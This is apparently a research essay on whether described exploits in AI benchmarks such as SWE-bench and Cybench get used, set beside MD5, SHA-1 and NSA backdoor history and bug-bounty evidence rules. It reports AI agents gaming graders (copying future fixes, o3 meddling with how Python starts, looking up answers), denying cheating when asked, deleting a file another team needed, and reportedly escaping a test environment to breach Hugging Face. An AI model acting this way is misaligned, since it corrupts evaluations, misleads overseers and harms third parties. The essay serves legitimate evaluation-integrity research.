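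The repairs greatly affected what models could solve. In one task, agents had to list the applications installed on a Mac, and the hidden test checked for the name "Sample" where the instructions led agents to report "Sample.app". No system had solved the original version, but all five systems tested solved it once the instructions mentioned the shorter name. On the new benchmark, the best system solves 99.4% of tasks. An agent that submits nothing fails every task, so the benchmark passes the empty-response test that Wang and colleagues recommend.

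### Six reports and their outcomes

The table compares six reports about SWE-bench and SWE-bench Pro. Three describe flaws that agents could exploit or that distorted scores in real evaluations, one describes an exploit researchers built, and two turned out to be harmless or wrong.

| Report | Described | Demonstrated | Seen in use | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench images contain future fixes | July 2025, by Epoch AI | 2025, in published traces | Yes, Claude 4 Sonnet | Fixed in 2025, with further cleanup in early 2026 |
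| SWE-bench Pro images contain future fixes | 2025, in a public issue | 2026, in Poolside's traces | Yes, in training and in released models | Users patched their own copies; Scale AI released a repaired version in October 2026 |
| Many SWE-bench Pro tasks have faulty tests or instructions | February 2026, by an independent auditor | July 2026, by OpenAI | Affected real scores, mostly by failing correct work | OpenAI kept its recommendation for four months; Scale AI repaired or removed the tasks |
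| A file in the agent's patch makes every SWE-bench test pass | 2026, by Wang and colleagues | Yes, with a working exploit | No known success; o3 tried a related trick | Their trial patch failed against a new attack |
| Agents can change SWE-bench's tests | 2025, by CAISI | No, because the grader restores the tests | Five models tried and gained nothing | No repair needed |
| Audits flagged faults in 45 SWE-bench Pro tasks | 2026, in Scale AI's audits | No, engineers rejected the flags | No | Engineers made no repair for those flags |

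In the fourth case, CAISI found that o3 had added a file intended to change how Python starts, so that the tests would load a newer version of the code. The attempt failed and was far from a working version of the conftest.py exploit, but it shows that a model can think of interfering with the test environment without a researcher asking it to.

The last row shows the clearest set of false alarms. Of the 45 rejected flags, 26 claimed that the instructions gave away the solution. Dan and colleagues could test such claims without a model having to cheat, by comparing the instructions with the hidden tests and the reference solution. Checking the false alarms took engineers' time but avoided needless changes to the tasks.

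For both commit-history flaws, the public evidence of use came from agents trying to complete ordinary tasks. A maintainer who waited for a purpose-built exploit might have seen evidence of real cheating first. The shortcut CAISI found in its CVE-Bench logs also came from ordinary runs, and the benchmark's developers released an updated version that closed several such loopholes.

### Why one audit found 0.3% and another 37.1%

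Two audits of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, reported very different figures for cheating. CAISI found successful cheating in at least 0.3% of runs. Kouremetis found it in 37.1% of passes under the baseline prompt and described the problem as "an order of magnitude worse" than earlier audits had suggested.

CAISI's percentage is a share of all runs, while Kouremetis's is a share of passing runs only. Kouremetis's figure as a share of all runs is 15%, as given in the first section. Using that figure reduces the ratio between the two audits' percentages from about 124 to about 50, which still leaves most of the gap unexplained.

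The two evaluations differed in their tools, models and tasks. Kouremetis gave every model dedicated tools for searching the web and reading pages, while agents in CAISI's logs had to find published solutions through general command-line and Python tools. CAISI's models included several from 2024, such as GPT-4o, while most of Kouremetis's 22 models were from 2026. CAISI used 40 challenges, and Kouremetis used 23 of medium difficulty.

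Kouremetis also used a broader test for cheating than CAISI did. Kouremetis counted a pass as cheated if the trace contained signs of cheating, whether or not the model needed the help. CAISI looked for challenges that an agent had solved by finding the answer or a walkthrough, and had people confirm each case. As the Cursor results show, a model that looks up an answer can often solve the task without it. The 26.1% of tasks that models solved without cheating in Kouremetis's study is therefore a low estimate of the share they could have solved honestly.

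No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so nobody can say how much each contributes. An earlier audit that Kouremetis cites found cheating in 3.4% of successful Cybench traces. The 37.1% figure has the same denominator, which is further evidence that the choice of denominator is only a small part of the explanation.

A third way of counting includes failed attempts. Under Kouremetis's baseline prompt, models tried to cheat in 33.0% of runs, about twice the share in which they cheated and passed. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also counts attempts. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in AISI's cybersecurity tests cheated and that most would not admit it when asked. A Chinese news report, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1%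 (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4.

Failed attempts to cheat leave the score unchanged, so they are a poor measure of how inflated a benchmark is. They are better evidence of what a system would do if a maintainer left a gap open. A low rate of successful cheating can mean either that models rarely try or that the evaluation stops them.

### Newer models and larger consequences

Gray Swan, a testing company, produced the December 2026 report that Cawley relayed, in which the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat much less. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), Gray Swan ran each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeated every variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

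InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) adds rates of 4.1% for both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7. The improvement therefore doesn't extend to every recent model.

Gray Swan's definition covers more than evaluation exploits. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team still needed. The results are good evidence about models' general tendency to take improper shortcuts, but they don't show how often a model would exploit a particular flaw in SWE-bench.

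In Scale AI's tests, which offer a more direct comparison, Claude Opus 5 had open internet access and contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs, downloading the task's own repository in 25. Cursor had found Opus 4.8 looking up the fix online in 57% of runs. Better behaviour may explain part of the difference. The repaired tasks may also explain part of it, because an agent has less reason to search for the answer when the instructions are complete. The two teams also used different setups.

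Maintainers have reason to fix a grader even if the best-behaved models rarely exploit it, because a public benchmark also ranks models that cheat more often.

An exploit can also cause harm beyond an invalid score. InternetUA reported that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while trying to find the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI could discard or correct an invalid score, but that would not undo the breach. An estimate of how many points an exploit might add leaves out this kind of harm.

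AISI recorded a less serious incident in which a configuration error made a task impossible to complete normally. The model kept looking for a solution and ran code that contacted internet services outside AISI's systems, which set off a security alert. 茄子 reports that the incident caused no damage and leaked no information, and that AISI then strengthened its safeguards. An error that seems only to make a task unfair can therefore also lead an agent to use forbidden methods.

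### Missing cases

We can't tell from these cases how often a described exploit later appears in a real evaluation. People write about the exploits that models used, while a flaw that a maintainer quietly removes may leave only a small change in the code. Epoch AI's comment on future commits was an aside in a post about disk space. It now looks like a prediction that came true because a model later used the flaw, but few people would have had a reason to remember the comment otherwise.

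Models may have used a described exploit without anyone noticing, because most evaluators don't publish their traces and few search old ones. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels that benchmark "Flawed", and Epoch AI removes later repository history and blocks internet access when it runs the tasks. New runs with these protections can't show whether a model would have used the original flaw.

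A fair estimate would need a list of described exploits compiled before anyone looked for evidence of use, including those that no model was found to use. Scale AI's record of 200 flagged tasks is a partial example, since engineers checked every flag and recorded the ones they rejected. It can show how often an audit is right about a defect, but not how often a model exploits one. Someone could start to estimate that by searching later traces for each of the 219 flaws that Wang and colleagues listed.

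## How theoretical weaknesses fared in computer security

Computer security has a much longer record of described flaws than AI evaluation does. The line "That vulnerability is completely theoretical" still circulates in the field. L0pht, a group of hackers in Boston, put it on their website in the 1990s, attributed it to Microsoft, and added their own slogan underneath, "Making the theoretical practical since 1992."

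Nobody has confirmed which flaw the line was about. *That Vulnerability is “Theoretical”!*, a post by the software flaw database OSVDB, collected several L0pht members' recollections. Weld Pond remembered a Microsoft spokesperson's remark and thought it might have been about a remote-login protocol, while Space Rogue thought of a different flaw in Windows NT. Weld Pond dated the slogan to about 1995. Mudge connected it with L0phtCrack, a tool for recovering Windows NT passwords, but two years after Weld Pond's date, *Hackers keep the heat on Windows NT security* (Lange, 1997) reported that tool as new.

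The line is therefore poor evidence of what Microsoft said, but vendors did dismiss flaws this way. Schneier (2001) complained in his security newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*, that a vendor could call a flaw theoretical if a researcher published scientific details without code. His example was HDCP, Intel's system for encrypting digital video. The researcher Niels Ferguson found a flaw in it but withheld the details for fear of prosecution under US copyright law, and Intel dismissed his finding as theoretical. In 2010 someone posted the system's master key online, and Intel confirmed it was genuine. Schneier also thought it wrong to publish vulnerabilities without real evidence.

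Stories like these are a biased sample because people mostly remember the dismissals that turned out to be wrong. A fairer method is to choose weaknesses when researchers first publish them and follow what happens next.

### Two files with the same fingerprint

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short, fixed-length string, which serves as the file's fingerprint. A collision is a pair of different files with the same fingerprint. Collisions must exist, since there are more possible files than fingerprints, but a good hash function makes them infeasible to find. For an *n*-bit fingerprint, finding a collision by trial and error takes about 2^(*n*/2) attempts, which is 2^64 for the hash function MD5 and 2^80 for its successor SHA-1.

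Collisions matter because a digital signature covers only the fingerprint. An attacker can prepare a harmless file and a harmful one with the same fingerprint, have a trusted organisation sign the harmless one, and copy the signature to the other. The attacker has to construct both files, because a collision attack doesn't produce a match for a file somebody else wrote.

MD5 reads a file in blocks. Its core function combines each block with a running 128-bit value, which always starts from the same constant. Dobbertin (1996), in *The Status of MD5 After a Recent Attack*, found two different blocks that produced the same result, but only from a starting value he chose. The search took about ten hours on a PC. He wrote that the attack did not yet threaten practical uses, but that he expected further work to extend it to the standard starting value. He advised against using MD5 in future signature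 schemes and recommended SHA-1 or RIPEMD-160.

Xiaoyun Wang and Hongbo Yu removed the restriction in 2004 and presented real collisions. The two files still had to be identical up to the point where the colliding blocks began. Researchers used the method in 2005 to make two certificates with the same signature, but both had to name the same owner. *Attacks on Cryptographic Hashes in Internet Protocols* (Hoffman and Schneier, 2005) describes a debate at the time over whether and how to respond, based partly on misunderstandings of the news. In 2007 Marc Stevens, a Dutch cryptographer, developed the chosen-prefix collision, in which the two files can begin differently.

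A website's certificate states who owns its encryption key. A certificate authority, a company that browsers trust, signs it. Sotirov, Stevens and colleagues (2008), in *MD5 considered harmful today*, collected about 30,000 certificates from trusted authorities and found that about 9,000 used MD5. Six authorities had issued such certificates that year. The team concluded that these companies had ignored every warning and decided to attack one of them, RapidSSL:

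1. They designed two certificates with the same MD5 fingerprint. One was for an ordinary website, and the other would make its holder a certificate authority.
2. They had to predict the serial number and time that RapidSSL would put on the first certificate. RapidSSL numbered its certificates in sequence and issued each one six seconds after the customer's final click, so they bought certificates to advance the counter to the right number.
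3. They computed the collision in a little over a day, mostly on a cluster of 200 PlayStation 3 consoles.
4. They sent their request at the predicted moment and copied RapidSSL's signature to the second certificate.

The team failed on the first three weekends because of timing and succeeded on the fourth, spending $657 on certificate fees. They could now impersonate any website to any common browser. They had backdated their certificate to expire in 2004, which made it nearly useless to a thief.

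RapidSSL's owner, Verisign, stopped using MD5 for RapidSSL certificates almost immediately and had already planned to stop using it in its other website certificates by the end of January 2009. According to CWI, the Dutch research institute where Stevens worked, the demonstration convinced Microsoft and several governments to bar certificate authorities from using MD5 signatures starting 15 January 2009. That date was two weeks after the demonstration and more than twelve years after Dobbertin's advice.

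Microsoft overlooked one of its own services, which used MD5 to sign licences for remote-desktop software. In February 2010 attackers apparently used a collision to turn one of those licences into a certificate for signing Windows programs. The certificate let them disguise the spy malware Flame as a Windows update. Researchers announced Flame's discovery in May 2012, so the forgery had gone unnoticed for more than two years.

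Microsoft's *Flame malware collision attack explained* (2012) notes that versions of Windows older than Vista would have accepted the attackers' software without any collision. The weakness in MD5 let the attack work on newer versions too. CWI found that the attackers used an unknown variant of the published method. They may have been developing this variant before Stevens and his colleagues released their code in June 2009.

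The MD5 case supports heeding early warnings, but it also shows why people ignored them. After the 1996 warning, nobody could produce a collision until 2004, and nobody used one against a real certificate authority until 2008. The 2008 demonstration persuaded the industry to act, but companies concentrated on the kind of certificate that Sotirov and colleagues had attacked, even though their report had also named software signing as a possible target. Microsoft responded more broadly to Flame, invalidating the licensing service's entire certificate hierarchy, including certificates that no attacker was known to have used.

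### SHA-1, and a weakness that stayed on paper

SHA-1, which Dobbertin had recommended, went through similar stages. In 2005 researchers described a theoretical way to find collisions in far fewer than 2^80 attempts. NIST, the US standards agency, advised replacing SHA-1 by 2010, but Sotirov and colleagues wrote in 2008 that the replacement had barely begun. Microsoft still used SHA-1 for its new licensing certificates in 2012, though it also stopped Windows from trusting them for anything else.

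| Step | MD5 | SHA-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious weakness published | 1996 | 2005 |
| First public collision | 2004 | 2017 |
| First chosen-prefix collision | 2007 | 2020 |
| Authorities had to stop issuing new website certificates | January 2009 | January 2016 |
| Known malicious use | 2010, found in 2012 | None |

Unlike with MD5, certificate authorities stopped issuing SHA-1 certificates a year before anyone had produced a collision. In October 2015 Stevens and two colleagues published the same kind of partial result for SHA-1 that Dobbertin had for MD5, and the industry then dropped a proposal to keep issuing SHA-1 certificates through 2016. A partial result was enough this time, probably because people remembered MD5. Nobody is known to have attacked SHA-1 the way Flame's makers attacked MD5. That could be because the industry moved in time or because SHA-1 was harder to attack, and the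 record doesn't show which.

Early estimates of the computation needed to find a SHA-1 collision were too low. In 2007 a group in Graz, Austria, estimated that it would take fewer than 2^61 computations and recruited volunteers' computers to search for a collision. After 18 months they had covered less than a tenth of the search space. The collision that researchers at CWI and Google published in February 2017 took about 2^63 computations, at least four times the Graz estimate.

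Another theoretical attack on MD5 is not known to have become practical. In 2009 Yu Sasaki and Kazumaro Aoki published a method for finding a file that matches a given fingerprint, which would be much more damaging than a collision. It needs about 2^123 computations, compared with 2^128 for trial and error. Dobbertin had a partial collision that ran overnight on a PC, while Sasaki and Aoki's method needed about 2^60 times more computation than any computer could perform. Both attacks began as theory, so calling an attack "theoretical" gives little indication of how soon it will work.

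### Two suspicions about the National Security Agency

A collision is easy to check once somebody finds it. A claim that a designer hid a weakness on purpose is harder to settle, because the evidence may be a secret only the designer has.

NIST standardised the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG in 2006, after the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, had promoted it. Encryption depends on such generators for its secret keys. Dual_EC_DRBG uses two published constants, *P* and *Q*, which are points on an elliptic curve, a kind of equation whose solutions can be added together and multiplied by whole numbers. The generator holds a secret number *s*. At each step it computes *sQ*, outputs most of the digits of the result's first coordinate, and derives its next secret from *sP*.

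Suppose someone knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. That person can take one output, try about 65,000 possibilities for the missing digits and recover *sQ*. Multiplying by *d* gives

*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*,

which yields the next secret and therefore every later output.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, both then at Microsoft, described this weakness in a short conference talk in 2007. They chose their own constants, so they knew *d*, and showed that about 32 bytes of output were enough to predict the rest. This proved that whoever generated the official constants could have kept a key, but not that anyone had. Shumow and Ferguson said explicitly that they were not accusing NIST. No outsider could have demonstrated the attack on the official constants, because computing *d* from *P* and *Q* is infeasible.

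NIST left the generator in its standard for six more years. In September 2013 news reports based on documents from the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden strongly supported the suspicion, and within days NIST advised against using the generator. Cook (2026) states as fact in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* that the NSA inserted a backdoor. In 2015 the network company Juniper found unauthorised code in its firewalls. Researchers traced part of it to somebody replacing the constant *Q* with their own, apparently to exploit the weakness that Shumow and Ferguson had described.

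The second suspicion concerned the elliptic curves themselves. NIST published a set of them in 2000, and they secure much of the web's traffic. Each has the form *y*² = *x*³ − 3*x* + *b*, and the designers derived *b* by hashing a number called a seed. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) says the NSA supplied the seeds without explanation. If the agency knew of a secret class of weak curves, it could have tried seeds until one produced a weak curve.

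Critics showed that such manipulation was possible in principle. *How to manipulate curve standards* (2015) estimates how much work sabotage would take, but states that it does not review which standards anyone actually sabotaged. In 2017 the cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange described a technique that would need about 2^70 possible seeds to choose from and assumed a class of weak curves that nobody had found. In *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma* (2015), Koblitz and Menezes thought it implausible that the NSA had exploited a weakness that everyone else had missed for more than 15 years. They also recalled that supporters of a rival method had made a similar accusation against an earlier NSA signature algorithm in the 1990s.

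Jerry Solinas of the NSA, who generated the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves, said he had hashed a joke sentence he could no longer remember. The hosts of the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever (2023) expected that finding the sentence would end serious concern. In October 2026 Anthropic traced the seeds to drand48, an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock, rather than to a sentence. Valsorda (2026) reproduced the result with his own program in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*. The seed for P-256, the most widely used curve, comes from the clock setting for 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997.

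That leaves much less room for manipulation. The years 1997 and 1998 contain about 63 million seconds, and Valsorda also allows a choice among the first 16 usable seeds from each starting time, which makes about a billion (2^30) possibilities. The NSA could therefore have targeted only a weakness that affects at least about one curve in a billion. The technique of Bernstein and Lange would need a trillion times as many possibilities. The procedure produces about twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and nobody knows why the others were dropped, but the allowance of 16 covers this.

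The suspicion did some harm, but how much is unclear. Cook writes that it held back adoption of the NIST curves. Valsorda writes that practitioners had no serious concerns and that the damage was to wider confidence. People who avoided the NIST curves could use Bernstein's Curve25519, which is also sound, so they lost little by acting on the false suspicion.

Both suspicions involved the same agency and unexplained constants. But Shumow and Ferguson had identified the secret that would open the backdoor and shown how to use it, while the seed theory required a further discovery that nobody had made. This difference was visible in 2007, without documents or a confession, and it would have justified replacing the constants in Dual_EC_DRBG immediately.

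### How many catalogued flaws attackers use

To measure how often flaws lead to attacks, which famous cases can't show, researchers use CVE, a public catalogue of reported software vulnerabilities. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) compared about 192,000 CVE entries with security companies' records of attacks and found signs of exploitation for about 12,000, or roughly 6%. The US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, which requires stronger evidence, contains less than 1% of CVE entries.

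The true share could be higher than either figure. Detection systems mostly recognise network attacks for which someone has already written a signature, and they easily miss a careful attack on a few targets, such as Flame. Newer entries have also had less time to attract attackers. The figures could also be too high, because a sensor can record a harmless scan as an attack.

Most CVE entries describe flaws that a vendor or researcher has already accepted as real, so these figures do not measure how often theoretical claims prove true. The 6% is closer to a measure of how often anyone uses a real flaw. The other 94% were not necessarily safe to ignore. Owners patched many of them, and attackers need only one working flaw to break in, so they leave most of the rest alone.

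### What carries over to AI evaluations

The MD5 story applies best where an optimiser of growing ability searches for weaknesses. Cryptographers kept improving their attacks, and each published result gave the next group a better starting point. AI models are improving much faster than those attacks did. Dobbertin's prediction took eight years to come true, while Epoch AI's remark that models might one day read fixes from SWE-bench's history came true in less than two months. A maintainer who judges that an exploit is beyond current models should expect that judgement to go out of date quickly.

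The hash functions are also a poor guide to training because attackers had to break them deliberately. Forging a certificate took expertise, money and four weekends of work. Training also reinforces exploits that a model finds by accident. The 6% figure may therefore be too low for simple flaws in a training grader, since a training run makes many attempts at every task, while attackers pick the most profitable targets. It may be too high for elaborate exploits, which a model is unlikely to find by accident and would have to plan.

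Developers can also search their own traces for a given flaw, whereas people who compile CVE statistics rely on sensors in other people's networks. Until someone searches traces for a large set of described exploits, the security figures cannot replace a measured rate of how often such exploits are used in evaluations.

Benchmarks are also often easier to fix. Retiring MD5 required certificate authorities, browser makers and website owners to change their systems while old certificates were still in use, so it made some sense to ask how urgent the danger was. A benchmark maintainer can often delete leaked answers or change a grader in a day, without anyone else's permission. It is harder to deal with the old copies and old scores that remain in use.

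## What bug bounties and AI flaw-reporting schemes require

Organisations that receive many reports of security flaws have written rules about the evidence they want. The strictest rules are those of bug bounties, programmes that pay outsiders for finding flaws. Many bounties require a working exploit. They use this rule to decide whom to pay, so it may not suit a benchmark maintainer who has to decide whether a flaw is real, whether to fix it and whether to warn anyone.

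### Paying, fixing and warning

In late 2025 someone reported a bug in curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet. If a web address began with a dot, curl could accept a security certificate it should have rejected. The internet's naming system doesn't allow such addresses, so an attacker would normally need access to the victim's machine. The maintainers fixed the bug on 8 December and added tests for it, but refused to list it in CVE, the vulnerability catalogue. The reporter appealed to MITRE, which helps run the catalogue, and MITRE upheld the refusal in June 2026.

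Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, explains the refusal in a post collected with his guide for reporters (Stenberg (2026), in *Do excellent vulnerability reports*). curl's code runs in about thirty billion installations, and each CVE entry creates work for security teams around the world, none of which falls on curl. Fixing the bug took little effort, so a remote risk was reason enough to do it, but warning everybody would have made so much work for others that it needed a better reason.

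Similarly, the code-hosting company GitHub gives the sender branded merchandise instead of money if a report leads to a change in code or documentation but doesn't demonstrate significant security impact. A refusal to pay is therefore weak evidence that a flaw is not worth fixing.

### What paying programmes demand

The Ethereum Foundation has some of the strictest rules. Someone who reports a flaw in the software that runs the Ethereum network must supply a proof of concept that works from start to finish, either on a private test network or in a reproducible test of the network's state. The submission form requires a "fully functional proof of concept", and submitting a report requires a small nonrefundable fee. If the proof is missing, the foundation discards the report without replying.

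The foundation does not accept a unit test as proof, because the test runs one piece of code by itself and defences elsewhere in the network might stop the attack. It also rejects exploits that start from an impossible state, such as a network with no validators (the participants who confirm transactions).

Closely similar versions of both problems occur in evaluations. A test showing only that an agent can edit SWE-bench's test files would have suggested an exploit that did not exist, because the grader restores those files. The WebArena exploit that approved its own answers started from a position no real agent would have.

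The Ethereum Foundation asks for much less when the bug is in a compiler, which translates source code into instructions a machine can run. The reporter supplies source code that compiles incorrectly, explains what should have happened, and compares the affected versions with one that behaves correctly. The reporter doesn't have to demonstrate an attack, because anyone can run the compiler and see the wrong result.

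Many grader flaws are more like compiler bugs than network attacks. A maintainer can check the summary.csv report by giving the grader an empty file and seeing whether the file passes. Requiring an AI agent to discover the trick first would add no evidence that the flaw exists.

GitHub asks for proof of harm as well as proof of the flaw. It treats a report as incomplete if the reporter writes that a problem "could lead to" something without showing that it does. It also rejects many reports it considers technically accurate. For example, a user who downloads a malicious project has chosen to trust it, so GitHub doesn't count the result as a failure of its own security.

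HackenProof hosts bounty programmes, and its general list of exclusions, *Out-of-Scope Bugs*, includes theoretical flaws that nobody could reasonably exploit, unverified output from automatic scanners, and outdated software without a working exploit. It also includes vulnerabilities that became public less than 30 days ago, some of which attackers may already be using. A programme can therefore exclude a flaw for reasons unrelated to whether it is real.

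### Rules that accept less than an exploit

International standards set a lower threshold for receiving a report. The vulnerability-disclosure standard from ISO/IEC (2018), a joint committee of two standards bodies, covers reports about "potential vulnerabilities". The table of contents published by DIN, the German standards institute, lists a contact mechanism as a required part of a disclosure policy and instructions on what a report should contain as only a recommended part. BSI, the British standards body, describes a process in which the vendor receives a report first and then verifies it.

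The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, set an explicit standard of evidence for the CVE catalogue. An organisation that assigns catalogue numbers should list a flaw if the flaw is or will become public, the product falls within the organisation's remit, and the organisation has "reasonable evidence" that the flaw exists. It should not wait for a fix. If it has made a reasonable effort and still can't decide, it should list the flaw so that people discussing it have a common name for it.

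The rules also allow for flaws that become serious later. For example, faster computers can make an old cryptographic algorithm insecure, and the catalogue can then list the weakness as a new vulnerability. Benchmark maintainers could likewise record an exploit now, while models are too weak to carry it out, and reconsider it as models improve.

However, the CVE Program accepts modest evidence only for a narrow class of flaws. To be catalogued, a flaw must have a security impact, such as giving an attacker more access. A grader that accepts an empty file inflates a score but gives nobody new access. The conftest.py exploit comes closer to qualifying because the agent's code takes control of the program that tests it, but a cataloguer would have to judge whether that violates a security policy. The rules also exclude products that were never publicly available, which would rule out a laboratory's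 private training graders.

AI companies that find flaws in large numbers face a higher standard. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, a six-month trial, lets them assign catalogue numbers themselves but requires reproducible evidence and human validation. They must also leave out flaws that matter only in unsupported or unrealistic installations. The requirements are stricter because these companies could produce enough reports to overwhelm the catalogue's users.

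According to SC Media, a flaw needs a CVE number, reliable proof that someone has exploited it or tried to, and an available remedy to enter the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. The catalogue helps people decide what to fix first. Its purpose and evidence requirements differ from those of CVE, which gives people a name for a flaw. A benchmark maintainer could likewise publish a described exploit as a known issue without claiming that any model has used it.

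Few programmes pay for analysis alone. The nearest example is a 2024 version of OpenAI's security bounty, which invited research papers on model safety and related concerns and offered a possible reward "in some very limited cases". It excluded ordinary reports of model safety issues because these are not separate bugs that someone can fix directly. That reason wouldn't apply to most grader flaws, which have a specific cause in the code.

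### Why curl stopped paying

People usually defend strict evidence rules by saying that maintainers have too little time to check every claim. curl's experience shows how much work that checking can be. Its bounty opened in April 2019, and when Stenberg announced its closure, he reported that it had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. In 2025 the programme received a flood of AI-generated reports, often unchecked by the people who sent them.

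In July 2025, Stenberg said that about 5% of that year's submissions had been genuine vulnerabilities, according to CoClaw, a website that traced the bounty's history. He said each report took three or four members of a seven-person team between 30 minutes and three hours each, which is 1.5 to 12 person-hours in total. At those rates, the team had to check about 20 reports to find one vulnerability, which took 30 to 240 person-hours.

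A bounty attracts more careless reports when reports take little effort to write. Suppose a programme pays $1,000 and a careless report has a 1% chance of succeeding. The report is worth $10 on average to its sender. If it takes a day to write, it isn't worth the effort, but if a language model produces it for a few cents, sending hundreds is profitable, and the programme has to spend hours checking them. A non-refundable fee of $20 would turn the average gain into a loss of $10, which is presumably why the Ethereum Foundation charges one. The fee would also deter some honest reporters who can't be sure their finding qualifies.

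Stenberg tried other remedies before curl ended its bounty on 31 January 2026. LWN, a free-software news site, reports that he required people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes the project's conclusion that rewards give people strong incentives to "make up 'problems' in bad faith".

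Others facing the same problem responded differently. GitHub wrote that it didn't want to follow the programmes that had shut down, so it kept its bounty and enforced its demand for a working exploit more strictly. In April 2026 a newsletter by Stenberg linked to a report that the Internet Bug Bounty, which had supported curl's programme, had paused its payouts (Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*).

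Stenberg also thought AI could be useful for finding flaws. He knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections, according to a news report quoted in Tsai's *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. A ban on AI would have excluded those reports too.

curl went on accepting reports without paying for them. It tried taking them on GitHub, decided that this was a mistake, and returned to the bounty platform HackerOne on 1 March, as explained by Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*. By April reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, but 15% to 16% of them now described confirmed vulnerabilities, according to Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*.

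AI tools were improving around the time the bounty ended, which may also explain why the reports got better. Maintainers of more than 20 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they had seen the same trend. It is fair to conclude that removing the money did not reduce the number of reports and may have discouraged the worst ones.

### What AI-built exploits change

Curl's maintainers still had more invalid reports to handle after the quality of reports improved. For every 100 reports in 2025, they confirmed about five vulnerabilities and spent time on the other 95. At twice that rate, with 15.5% confirmed, they would confirm 31 of 200 reports and have 169 others to handle, although more of those now identified ordinary bugs. In May 2026, more than one report a day was arriving, according to a post by Stenberg quoted in Willison (2026).

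The confirmed reports also create work. For each one, Stenberg verifies the claim, judges its importance, writes a patch, works out when the bug first appeared and drafts a public advisory. A proof of concept saves effort mainly in verifying the claim, and it gives him a test for the patch.

The best argument for asking reporters for a demonstration is still that it saves maintainers work. In his guide for reporters, Stenberg points out that maintainers need a script that triggers the flaw in any case, so a reporter who leaves it out is passing the work to them. This is an argument about sharing work fairly, and it applies even when the maintainer already believes the report. A benchmark maintainer could ask for a short test for the same reason, without treating a report that lacks one as false.

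In September 2026, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a serious memory error to curl and included a complete software environment for reproducing it. The curl team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. Stenberg called the report and the reproducible environment "awesome".

But a working exploit can also demonstrate a flaw that doesn't matter. Stenberg describes AI models finding what he calls "crazy combos", long sequences of options that make curl misbehave but that no real application is likely to use. AI-built exploits have made it easier to show that a flaw exists, but people still have to judge whether it could harm anyone, and they still have to repair it.

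Requiring a working exploit may not limit the number of reports. The Ethereum Foundation requires both a proof of concept and a fee, but still warns on its form of slow replies because of "a large increase in reports".

curl ended up limiting the flow by other means. Its maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026, and Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, reported almost no drawbacks for the team, though he didn't yet know whether attackers had benefited. Since 26 October the project has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can help to assess them. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly more time. More than 90% of submissions in recent years were below high severity, so most reports can now go through the public process.

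The balance is more favourable for evaluations. *Reporting Tasks as Reward-Hackable*, a proposal for having AI models report flawed training tasks, argues that checking a well-written report should be easier than finding the hack, even for a smaller model. This is plausible for a grader, because a maintainer can run the exploit, check whether the task was done and count the tasks that share the faulty code.

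The "crazy combos" objection is also weaker in training. No ordinary curl user would look for a strange sequence of options that breaks the program, but training can reinforce one that raises a model's score.

Reports about benchmarks have also been more accurate so far. In the large automated audit described earlier, reviewers judged 73% of a sample of major findings fully correct, while 5% to 16% of curl's reports proved to be vulnerabilities. The two figures measure different things, because a benchmark finding can be correct without being exploitable. Still, a maintainer who receives a few reports this accurate has less reason than curl's maintainers to insist on an exploit. Reports could become less accurate if someone started paying for each finding, since nobody had a financial reason to pad the audit.

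### OpenAI's bounties

OpenAI runs several bounties with different standards of proof. Its security programme pays the most, and its top reward for exceptional critical findings rose to $172,000 in November 2026 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*).

In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a separate Safety Bug Bounty for problems that could cause harm without being security vulnerabilities. One category covers hidden text that takes control of a user's AI agent and makes it leak information or do something harmful, and the attack must work at least 50% of the time to qualify. For other potentially harmful actions by an agent, the reporter must indicate "plausible and material harm", which is a lower standard than proof that harm occurred. SecurityWeek reports a maximum reward of $7,500, for high-severity problems that can be consistently reproduced.

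The safety bounty excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, but a private programme pays for one kind. The programme originally offered $25,000 for a single prompt that made the model answer all five biosafety questions in a set, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*. OpenAI later raised the reward to $50,000 and made the programme ongoing. An argument that such a prompt probably exists would earn nothing, because OpenAI pays for the working prompt.

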